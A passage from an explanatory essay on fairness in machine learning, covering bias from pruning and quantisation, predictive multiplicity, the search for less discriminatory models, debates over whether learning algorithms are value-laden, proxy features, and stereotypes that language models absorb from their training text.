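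Those are relative increases from low starting points. Men's false positive rate rose from 0.9 to about 1.4 per cent, and women's from 4.1 to about 4.4 per cent. The false negative rate rose more for women, from 19 to about 27 per cent, than for men, from 63 to about 68 per cent. A nearly unchanged average can therefore hide larger changes within groups, but which group appears to suffer more depends on the measure.

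*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traces such differences partly to how close a group's cases lie to the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes. A small change to the weights can put a borderline case on the other side of that line, so predictions change more often for groups with many borderline cases.

Results for language models fit this explanation. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised versions of ten models. Up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the average bias score did not change, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Quantisation did not make the models more biased overall, but bias rose by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and fell by up to 14.1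 per cent for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable. A fairness test on the original model is therefore poor evidence of how the quantised version treats a particular group.

### How far training for the worst-off group helps

Across three tasks, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points, while average accuracy usually fell by no more than a few points. Their method requires each person's group label during training but not afterwards. But it can't help if the model class contains no rule that works for everyone. In the two-group example, a learner without access to group membership could protect B only by giving everyone the same prediction, which would lower B's error from 90 to 50 per cent and raise A's from 10 to 50.

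The gains can also shrink when the make-up of the minority group differs between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this, for example by changing which bird species the group contained, and one leading method's performance fell by about 34.7 per cent. Methods of this kind protect the minority as it appears in the training data, and a sample of 56 photographs may not represent it well.

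*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group-robust training on chest X-rays reached 74.5 per cent accuracy in the worst group and 78.9 per cent on average. This gap of 4.4 percentage points is much smaller than the gap under ordinary training in the hair-colour experiment.

Adjusting a model after training may sometimes do more than changing how it is trained. Some systems give a set of possible answers, such as three possible diagnoses, and aim for a chosen level of coverage, the rate at which the set includes the right answer. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found that setting a separate threshold for each group largely determined coverage for the worst-off group, regardless of how the model was trained. Robust training still tended to make that group's sets smaller, and so more informative. But separate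 thresholds require information about each person's group at the time of prediction, which raises the same legal and moral dispute as before.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

So far, the question has been how errors fall on groups. Underdetermination also affects individuals, because several models can be equally accurate and give the same person different predictions. This is predictive multiplicity. Researchers call a collection of nearly equal models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of a crime. It contains every rule h in the model class for which

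L(h) ≤ L(best rule) + ε

where ε is the extra error the developer will tolerate. Equal accuracy says little about how much the models agree. If two models are each wrong about 30 people in 100, they may make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different ones and disagree about 60 people.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often models disagree, using records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which has used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models chosen at random agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, so for roughly 30 per cent the prediction depended on which model was used. The models mostly disagreed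 about people near the decision boundary.

This is more agreement than earlier studies found on benchmark data such as COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as not allowing progress in rehabilitation to raise anyone's score, may have ruled out more eccentric models. The 78 models were also only those found in a time-limited search, so disagreement across the full Rashomon set could be greater.

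Multiplicity can arise even when the design stays the same, because training usually involves random steps. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues that found fairness scores varied substantially between training runs for this reason. A developer's model could therefore pass a fairness audit after one run and fail it after the next. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that more flexible models disagreed less when the flexibility also made them more accurate. Combining several models and withholding a prediction when they disagreed also helped, though someone still has to decide what to do for patients who receive no prediction.

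### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

If an equally good model would have approved Ana, the bank cannot say that accuracy required it to refuse her. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this kind of arbitrariness does not usually wrong anyone in itself. For example, an employer choosing between two equally promising candidates may reasonably pick either. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because the same people can then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

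Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten. In both cases a suitable applicant to all ten receives one wrongful rejection on average, so auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference. Creel and Hellman therefore favour adding some randomness to decisions, so that the same people are not rejected everywhere.

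Randomness is less attractive when there is only one decision-maker, as in a prison system, because a person cannot take the case elsewhere. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. For people released in 2019, this gave a false positive rate of 27.8 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for their ordinary models, but raised the false negative rate from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Among the 1,881 releases, about 200 fewer people were wrongly flagged and about 80 more reoffenders were missed. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy does not measure.

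### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If many models are about equally accurate, some will probably treat groups more equally than others, and a developer can look for those.

This matters in American law because, under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. A firm can defend the practice as necessary for its business, but it may still lose if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such claims can arise in employment, lending and housing, and that several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for alternatives. An April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies but did not repeal the statutes.

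*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) trained many models on each of several datasets and kept the top 5 per cent for accuracy, which left between 250 and 464 models per dataset. Models with similar accuracy often differed meaningfully in how evenly they selected people from different groups, and choosing for accuracy alone rarely produced a model that also did well on fairness. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across different families of model as well as within one. It also describes two credit models that could not be distinguished by comparing outcomes, because they made identical predictions even though gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history.

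A firm looking for a less discriminatory model could always train one more, so it needs a way to decide when it has searched enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies the cost.

The fairest of hundreds of models may have scored well partly by luck, so the firm should also test it on data not used in the search. In the Catalan study, the ordinary models' false positive rates on the training data differed by 30.1 points between the best- and worst-treated groups. Searching for fairer models and applying the lowest-risk policy reduced this gap to 14.2 points. But for the 2019 releases, the ordinary models' gap was only 2.5 points, so there was little to remove. The gap in the training data is an unreliable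 guide to how much a search will achieve in use.

### Does the bias lie in the data or the algorithm?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on Senegalese faces would make everyone look African. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts the heated dispute this started between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers behind *Gender Shades*. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) quotes a similar view from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who argued that learning algorithms cannot be racist or sexist because they are mathematical formulas that know nothing about race or gender.

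Part of this disagreement is over the word "algorithm", which can mean a general learning procedure, the model it produces, or the whole system that an institution uses. Domingos is right that empirical risk minimisation does not refer to race, but it can still treat groups unequally. Because it minimises average error, a group that makes up a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence over which rule it selects.

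Sagawa and colleagues kept the celebrity photographs the same and changed only the training method and the penalty, and accuracy in the worst-served group more than doubled. Unequal performance therefore does not come only from data. In other cases, data matter just as much. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost as a measure of illness, and no choice of loss function could have revealed that it was a poor one.

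A disparity usually cannot be divided into percentages that come from each source. In the job-change example, B's high error rate depends both on a pattern in the data and on a model class that cannot express that pattern. If either were different, the gap could disappear. It is more useful to ask which change would help and whom it would harm.

Sometimes the only sensible fix is to change the rule. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names had no errors to correct, but a random order would have spread the delay across pupils regardless of surname.

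## Whether learning from data can be free of value judgements

Somebody has to choose the model class, the loss function and the penalty on large weights, and these choices all affect who bears a model's errors. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Johnson (2024) argues that computer programs cannot make decisions free of human bias, even in principle, and that designers cannot avoid value judgements by considering only accuracy. Johnson cites a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 40 per cent of people thought that programs could make decisions without human bias.

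Data can record past injustice, companies choose projects for profit, and engineers have prejudices. Johnson sets all this aside and asks the narrower question of whether a superhuman engineer with no self-interest would still have to rely on social, ethical or political values to build a system that makes decisions about real people.

### From assumptions to values

Johnson's argument has five steps:

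1. Past cases never settle what to predict about new ones, because many rules fit the same cases.
2. Anyone who learns from data therefore needs assumptions that the data did not supply. Johnson calls these "canons of inductive inference". They include a scientist's preference for simple theories and the constraints an engineer builds into a program.
3. Different canons suit different problems, and logic alone does not say which to use, so somebody has to choose.
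4. The choice cannot rest on epistemic values alone, because no firm line separates them from social, ethical and political ones.
5. Even an ideal designer's algorithm is therefore value-laden if it makes decisions about people.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) likewise argues that machine learning cannot draw conclusions from data without some prior theory or concepts. Most disagreement is over the fourth step.

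Johnson's paper argues against the "value-free ideal" in science, which allows some values despite its name. In 1977, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards for choosing between theories. Under the ideal, scientists may use such standards when they draw conclusions, but not social or political goals. Johnson takes two objections to the ideal from the philosopher Helen Longino.

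Value judgements can enter into how people justify their standards for choosing theories. Kuhn's list of standards favours theories that agree with accepted ones. Some feminist philosophers favour novelty instead, because accepted theories have helped to sustain the oppression of women. Their reason is political, but Longino thinks that preferring agreement is political too, since it suits people who are satisfied with things as they are. Similarly, an engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one may have to defend the choice by explaining what the system is for.

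The other objection is that a standard can carry social values in a particular setting even if nobody appeals to those values. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, research on driving found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson traces the mistake to the standard of simplicity. The researchers assumed one kind of metabolism instead of two, and in a society that treats men as the default, they assumed a male one.

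The example shows how easily a social habit can pass for a scientific standard, but not that the two are inseparable. A single dose based on women's metabolism would have been just as simple, so simplicity does not explain why the researchers chose the male one. The assumption was also false, and a trial that compared the sexes could have revealed this. It could therefore have been rejected on grounds of accuracy alone, which is on Kuhn's list. Values more plausibly influenced which differences between patients the researchers chose to test for, since no trial can test for them all.

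Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no algorithm can learn without assumptions about the problem. This argument starts from mathematics, so it does not depend on historical examples or human weaknesses. Sterkenburg sets it out in three steps. If we assume nothing about a problem, accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that does not appeal to accuracy. Since a purely epistemic justification is hard to find, the natural alternative is to appeal to non-epistemic values.

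Dotan uses Wolpert's strong version of the theorem, which relies on a doubtful assumption about possible problems, but Sterkenburg points out that a weaker version would be enough for the first step. The difficulty comes after that step, because anyone who designs a lending model assumes something about lending.

### Sterkenburg's reply

In the December 2025 version of his paper, Sterkenburg begins by interpreting the claim that an algorithm is value-laden as a claim about the people who design it. If the claim means only that values helped cause their choices, it is trivially true, since somebody's values led to the project. The interesting question is what reasons the designers had for those choices.

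The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes between motivating and justifying reasons. For example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand health care for elderly people. His motivating reason is that he will make money, but he can also give the justifying reason that existing care is inadequate. A designer's reasons can likewise be motives, justifications or both.

Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and the assumptions the designer adds about a particular domain. Empirical risk minimisation is a general rule, and the choice of model class expresses the assumptions.

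The general rule has an epistemic justification because, with a large enough sample, it is guaranteed to lead very probably to a model close to the best in the model class. Theorists proved this without any particular lender or court in mind, and designers can rely on the proof whatever their politics. Simplicity also has a different status here than in Johnson's argument. The guarantee holds only if the complexity of the model class is limited, so designers have reason to limit it for the sake of accuracy.

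People make domain assumptions for an epistemic reason, which is to describe the domain correctly. For example, a chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of all the others. This is a belief about crystals, not a general preference for simple theories, and it need not depend on any political value. Sterkenburg thinks Johnson and Dotan move too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for general virtues, and from there to social values.

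A critic could ask what justifies the belief about crystals, and then what justifies that justification. Eventually there are no more reasons to give, which is the problem of induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Johnson suggests that deciding where to stop is a practical decision, and so depends on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that if nothing can ultimately justify induction, then social values can't either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. A lack of further epistemic reasons does not show that the belief rests on reasons of another kind.

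His main example is a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It took images of 16 by 16 pixels and gave each a label from 0 to 9. The training examples came from ZIP codes on post passing through Buffalo, New York. The team used a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors across the whole image. This design built in some of what the team knew about shapes, for example that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, and that a slightly shifted 7 is still a 7. It also left fewer parameters to learn, which the team said improved the chance of generalising correctly.

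Those were reasons to expect accurate predictions, but the team made some choices for other reasons. Their training method could not work with a count of misread digits, so they used squared error. They also had to choose the network's random starting weights and the function that each unit computes. Convenience influenced such choices, and the evidence did not determine any of them. Sterkenburg concludes that both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons enter the design of real algorithms. Buchholz and a co-author also defend a role for epistemic reasons, disputing the common view that only non-epistemic values can settle how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand.

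Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values. For fairness, it matters whom a convenient choice harms. Pruning a network saves memory, for example, but can add more errors for one group than for another. An engineer who accepts such a change for purely practical reasons is still accepting those errors on other people's behalf.

Reading digits also involves more obvious value judgements. Automating the work replaces the people who did it, and someone had to decide that Buffalo's post was representative enough. The team reported errors on writing styles missing from the training data. If few writers in the sample crossed their sevens, for instance, the system might misread the post of people who learned to write abroad. Sterkenburg accepts that social considerations may also affect the learning algorithm, since designers can't neatly separate it from earlier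 choices about the problem and the data.

The fourth step of Johnson's argument therefore fails as a general proof. Knowledge of the domain can settle a choice that the data leave open. Her conclusion could still be right for another reason, and Sterkenburg does not try to answer the argument he says most people consider the strongest.

### How much evidence is enough

That argument concerns inductive risk, which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a conclusion and the harm that would result. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson gives the example of software that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent might be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving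 car needs close to perfect accuracy to avoid pedestrians.

Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, considers a study of whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive causes needless alarm and regulatory costs, and a false negative harms people's health. Scientists have to weigh these outcomes when they set the level of statistical significance, and Douglas argues that similar judgements affect how they choose methods and interpret data.

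The same reasoning applies to detaining defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a crime if released. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means detaining someone who would have committed no crime, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, which means releasing someone who then commits one. As with the bank's threshold for refusing a loan, detention is the less costly choice on average when

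p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

| Cost of a false positive relative to a false negative | Threshold | Decision if p = 0.3 | Decision if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as bad | 0.17 | Detain | Detain |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | Release | Detain |
| Five times as bad | 0.83 | Release | Release |

None of these thresholds is neutral. A designer who picks 0.5 out of habit, or who trains a classifier just to make as few mistakes as possible, is treating the two errors as equally bad. Research can show how detention affects people's jobs and families and how crimes affect victims, but someone still has to weigh one harm against the other.

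Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, finds such trade-offs throughout the design of tools that predict reoffending. Sterkenburg lists the stages at which Biddle thinks developers must make value judgements: framing the problem, selecting data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose. Of these, choosing a conception of fairness is plainly a moral matter, while selecting data is partly a factual question about whom the tool will be used on.

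A common reply to Rudner, usually credited to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let others decide what to do. COMPAS appears to fit this description, because the developer's guide makes the risk assessment the first of five steps and leaves the rest to practitioners.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He answered that anyone who reports a probability of 0.6 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6. Defenders of the value-free ideal respond that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is not the same as accepting one. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a person to only calculating probabilities. But she points out that most machine learning systems go on to classify people, and that risk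 scores influence judges' rulings.

Separating probabilities from decisions is good practice because it shows others where the costs enter, but it does not always keep value judgements out of the probability. In the earlier example of one lending rule for two groups, 82 per cent of all applicants who had changed jobs defaulted, but only 10 per cent of those in group B did. Both figures are correct. Whether the bank gives a job changer from group B a score of 0.82 or 0.10 depends on whether it may use group membership, which is a legal and moral question.

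### Expecting the future to resemble the past

In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti argues that critics have concentrated on the canons and overlooked a more basic assumption, that new cases will resemble past ones. All learning from data makes this assumption, which philosophers call the uniformity of nature. It is harmless when biologists train a model to find where in DNA the copying of genes begins. Ratti thinks it is ethically loaded when the model is about people, who can reflect on their past and decide to live differently.

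A tool like COMPAS estimates what a defendant will do from what similar people have done. Ratti argues that this undermines the defendant's freedom to an open future. A court could instead consider whether the defendant regrets the crime, how sincere the defendant's plans are, or whether conditions such as poverty led to the offence. Ratti's objection is a reason not to use machine learning for such decisions at all, whereas designers could always hope to fix biased features or a badly chosen measure of performance by building a better model.

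A risk model only has to assume that the proportion of people who reoffend at each score will stay about the same, not that any individual must repeat the past. A calibrated score of 0.3 implies that seven in ten people with that score will not reoffend, so it is compatible with most of them changing their lives. A judge who takes remorse as a sign of lower risk also relies on the past, because only experience can show whether remorseful people reoffend less.

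Ratti's objection is stronger where prediction is the wrong aim. Many people think that punishment should depend on what an offender deserves, which no forecast can determine. In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo argue that prediction tools instead promote the view that punishment is meant to control crime. They think this happens whichever features a tool uses, because controlling crime requires predictions and the tool provides them. The argument shows that the tools suit this aim, but evidence about sentencing would be needed to show how far they change what judges are trying to achieve.

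### Which values may count

If designers can't avoid value judgements, they need a way to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes five approaches. Axiological approaches are based on the value itself, for example endorsing fairness and ruling out racism. Consequentialist approaches are based on the value's effects, and engineers often accept any value that does not reduce a model's performance. Functionalist approaches are based on the role the value plays in the reasoning, and coordinative approaches on whether a choice meets the standards other people expect. Systemic approaches are based on whether the whole social arrangement in which the work takes place is sound.

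The paper proposes judging these approaches by whether they lead to models that are adequate for their purpose in a given context, which requires a model to suit its users and circumstances as well as be accurate. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that scores the sentiment of CVs, rating "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive but a plain statement of interest in a job as neutral. Even if the tool measures sentiment well, it could disadvantage candidates from some cultural backgrounds. Adequacy for purpose is a sensible test of a model once people agree on the purpose. The paper accepts that some purposes should be rejected outright, but this test can't identify them.

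Douglas's position, which the paper classes as functionalist, is more useful for decisions based on thresholds. She holds that values may influence how much evidence we require but may not replace it. In the formula, values belong in the costs and should not alter the estimate of p. A bank may demand more certainty before refusing people because refusals harm them, but a preference for other customers does not justify raising its estimate of their risk.

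Someone must still decide whose costs should count. In the opening example, a default cost the bank four times as much as a lost customer, which put the threshold at one fifth. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant three times what it costs the bank. If the bank included this harm, a wrongful refusal would be as costly as a default, and the threshold would rise to one half. An applicant with a score of 0.3 would now get the loan, although the bank has learned nothing new about that person.

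### What someone refused a loan can object to

Suppose an applicant complains that a bank's model is unfair because it reflects the bank's values. Every model that makes such decisions reflects somebody's values, so the bank could admit this and still have treated the applicant fairly. But it can't defend itself by saying that the model simply follows the data, because the threshold for approval did not come from the data.

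The applicant has a better case against a particular choice. If the bank makes the factual claim that short job histories predict default, the applicant can ask for evidence that this holds for similar people. More loan files won't settle whether a default is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but if the bank says it is, the applicant can ask whose losses it counted and who authorised it to ignore the others. Johnson suggests that institutions set up ethical review boards for machine learning, like those that oversee research on human subjects. Such a board would need access to the design choices, which may be hard to get for proprietary tools like the one at issue in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin sentencing case that Biddle examines.

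Keeping epistemic reasons separate from political ones also protects the applicant. If every epistemic standard were really political, the bank could dismiss proof that its model is wrong about a group as a political preference.

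## How models pick up group membership and stereotypes

A bank that wants to keep race out of its lending decisions can delete the race column from its data. This often changes little, because other features, such as where people live, together carry much of the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding.

### Deleting the column

Suppose a bank has records on 500 past borrowers from group A, of whom 10 per cent defaulted, and 500 from group B, of whom 30 per cent defaulted. Nothing else in the records predicts default within either group. A default costs the bank four times as much as a lost customer, so it refuses anyone whose score, the model's predicted probability of default, is above 0.20. A model trained with group membership as an input gives everyone in A a score of 0.10 and everyone in B a score of 0.30, so the bank refuses everyone in B.

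The bank then deletes the column but keeps postcodes. Eighty per cent of B live in the east of the city, and 80 per cent of A live in the west. The east therefore has 400 borrowers from B, of whom 120 defaulted, and 100 from A, of whom 10 defaulted. The model gives everyone in the east a score of 0.26 and everyone in the west 0.14, and the bank refuses everyone who lives in the east.

Other features, such as the school someone attended, may divide the groups in the same way. The figures in the table apply when each extra feature has the same 80 to 20 split and is unrelated to the others within each group.

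| What the model uses | Refused in A | Refused in B | Average score in A | Average score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group column | 0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Postcode | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Postcode and two similar features | 10% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Postcode and four similar features | 6% | 94% | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Postcode alone predicts group correctly for 80 per cent of people, and all five features together do so for 94 per cent. The model learns which combinations of features went with default, and these happen to be the ones common in B. It does not work out anyone's group as a separate step. Real features overlap more than these, so each new one usually adds less information about group.

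In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used data from more than 58,000 Facebook users to predict personal traits from the pages those users had "liked". Their model distinguished African American from white users with an AUC of 0.95 and men from women with an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. A loan file contains less about someone's tastes, so a lender's model would probably do worse.

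A single feature can also be very informative about a few people and nearly useless for the rest. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. Having one of these initials multiplies the odds that someone is Asian or Pacific Islander rather than white by about nine, but 93 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames that begin with other letters.

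Language models can often identify a person's group without special training. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models which group a résumé was meant to suggest. The models were right for 98.5 to 100 per cent of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48 per cent of the Native American versions and 8 per cent of the white ones. When they failed on these last two groups, they mostly answered that they could not tell. The résumés included names as well as club memberships and languages, so these figures do not measure how well the models would do with anonymous résumés.

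### When a feature counts as a proxy

A ban on using race would achieve little if lenders could use postcodes instead. But most useful features correlate with race to some extent, and banning them all would leave a lender with almost nothing to base predictions on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of when a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute.

One account looks at statistical fit, or how strongly the feature correlates with the attribute. Suppose a hiring algorithm marks down graduates of five women's colleges. Nearly all of these graduates are women, but most women did not graduate from these colleges, so the account has to specify which kind of overlap matters. In *Feeney* (1979), almost all veterans were men, but the US Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for being male, partly because non-veterans included both sexes.

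On the information-value account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. The postcodes in the bank example meet this condition exactly:

P(Y = 1 | postcode, group) = P(Y = 1 | group)

Once we know someone's group, the postcode tells us nothing more about whether that person will default.

On an explanatory account, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against the group. The encyclopedia cites a 2025 paper in which Johnson argues that a proxy need not even correlate with the attribute. On a fourth account, a feature is a proxy if someone deliberately uses it to select for or against a group. The court in *Feeney* also relied on intention, finding no evidence that Massachusetts had given veterans preference in order to exclude women. People who accept the fourth account disagree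 about whether it covers a university that uses features other than race to make its student body more diverse.

The accounts disagree about the use of American ZIP codes in lending.

| Account | Is a ZIP code a proxy for race in lending? |
|---|---|
| Statistical fit | Yes, if the correlation is strong enough |
| Information value | No, because ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income |
| Explanation | Yes, because housing discrimination helped to produce the correlation |
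| Intention | Only if the lender uses ZIP codes to select people by race |

The information-value account is the easiest to test, because an analyst can add race to the model and see whether ZIP code still improves the predictions. But the account is too narrow, because it counts a feature as a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from race. A feature that owed nine tenths of its predictive power to race would not count. It seems better to measure how much predictive power a feature keeps once the model includes race. That would still not settle whether a lender may use the remaining predictive power, since differences in wealth can themselves come from past injustice.

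### Bias without a prejudiced belief

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Johnson argues that both human implicit bias and the bias of learned models can lie in how a person or model gets from information to a conclusion, even if nothing in the mind or the program states the stereotype. For example, someone might sincerely deny that older people are bad with computers, yet always explain things more slowly to customers with grey hair. Similarly, searching a lending model for a rule about race may turn up nothing, even though the model treats people much as such a rule would.

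Johnson also argues that these patterns can come from harmless-looking ways of processing information, such as expecting similar cases to turn out alike. This makes them hard to remove from both people and programs, because discouraging proxies risks making judgements less accurate. Johnson calls this the proxy problem and thinks it has no purely technical solution. In the bank example, deleting all five features would give everyone a score of 0.20, so the groups would be treated equally but the model could no longer tell individuals apart. If the recorded difference in defaults were real, the bank would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

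Despite the similarity, cognitive psychologists have warned that uncritically applying human tests of implicit bias to algorithms can be misleading, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### Can race be separated from what goes with it?

The discussion so far has treated race and postcode as separate facts about a person. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this separation in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). They object to a common causal test, under which a decision is discriminatory if it would have changed had the person's sex been different and certain other facts stayed the same.

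Such a test relies on a diagram of causes, in which sex might influence what someone studies, which in turn influences whether an employer hires them. It assumes modularity, which means that we could change one link in the diagram and leave the rest alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Similarly, shops' willingness to accept banknotes is part of what makes the notes money, not a separate effect of their being money. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the question of what would happen if we changed only a person's sex may have no clear answer.

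Naftali Weinberger replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that many experiments do not need to change anyone's race. A researcher who sends employers identical résumés under different names changes only a signal of race. Whether that signal affects the employer's decision is a clear question even if we haven't settled what race is.

This seems enough to defend the résumé experiment, although a name can also suggest class or nationality. It is less helpful to an auditor who has only a bank's past decisions and must choose which applicants to compare. Comparing Black and white applicants with the same postcode, school and wealth leaves out much of the disadvantage that comes with being Black in a segregated city, but ignoring those differences brings in facts that a lender might legitimately consider. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, this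 choice depends partly on what we think race is, and a causal diagram cannot determine it.

### What next-word prediction absorbs

A language model learns from text that people chose to write. During its main training, it reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable, usually by reducing a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

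Suppose that in the training text, "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" 90 times and by "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.9. A model that treated the two words equally would be worse at the task, so training pushes it to reproduce the imbalance.

The 90 per cent figure comes from what people write, and may differ from the share of nurses who are women. Writers tend to mention what seems unusual and leave out what seems obvious, so "male nurse" may be more common than "female nurse". They also write jokes, insults and stereotypes. The model has to predict all of this text, and its training does not mark which passages are true.

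Associations also spread beyond the sentences they came from. Earlier programs represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gave similar lists to words that people used in similar contexts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested such embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. For any word, they calculated

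association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Flowers had higher scores than insects, and names common among white Americans had higher scores than names common among Black Americans. Male names were closer to words about careers, and female names were closer to words about family. The embeddings also reflected real differences between occupations in the share of women, so the same learning method had picked up both prejudices and facts about employment.

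Researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction that separated male from female words in the lists of numbers representing them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. Words with similar stereotypes still had similar lists, so a model could still infer the bias from which words were close together. The bank's model could infer group membership from its remaining features in much the same way.

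Developers also choose which texts to keep. The encyclopedia describes filters meant to remove offensive language that also removed text in which LGBTQI+ people discussed sexual health. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found African American English in only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately.

After this stage, developers usually train the model on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can discourage open insults, but it can also favour the styles that raters prefer. Another study that *Dialect vs Demographics* cites found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American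 English.

### The same message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "be" can describe something that happens habitually. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their use of it. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used a second set of unpaired tweets, which could differ in topic as well as dialect. They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

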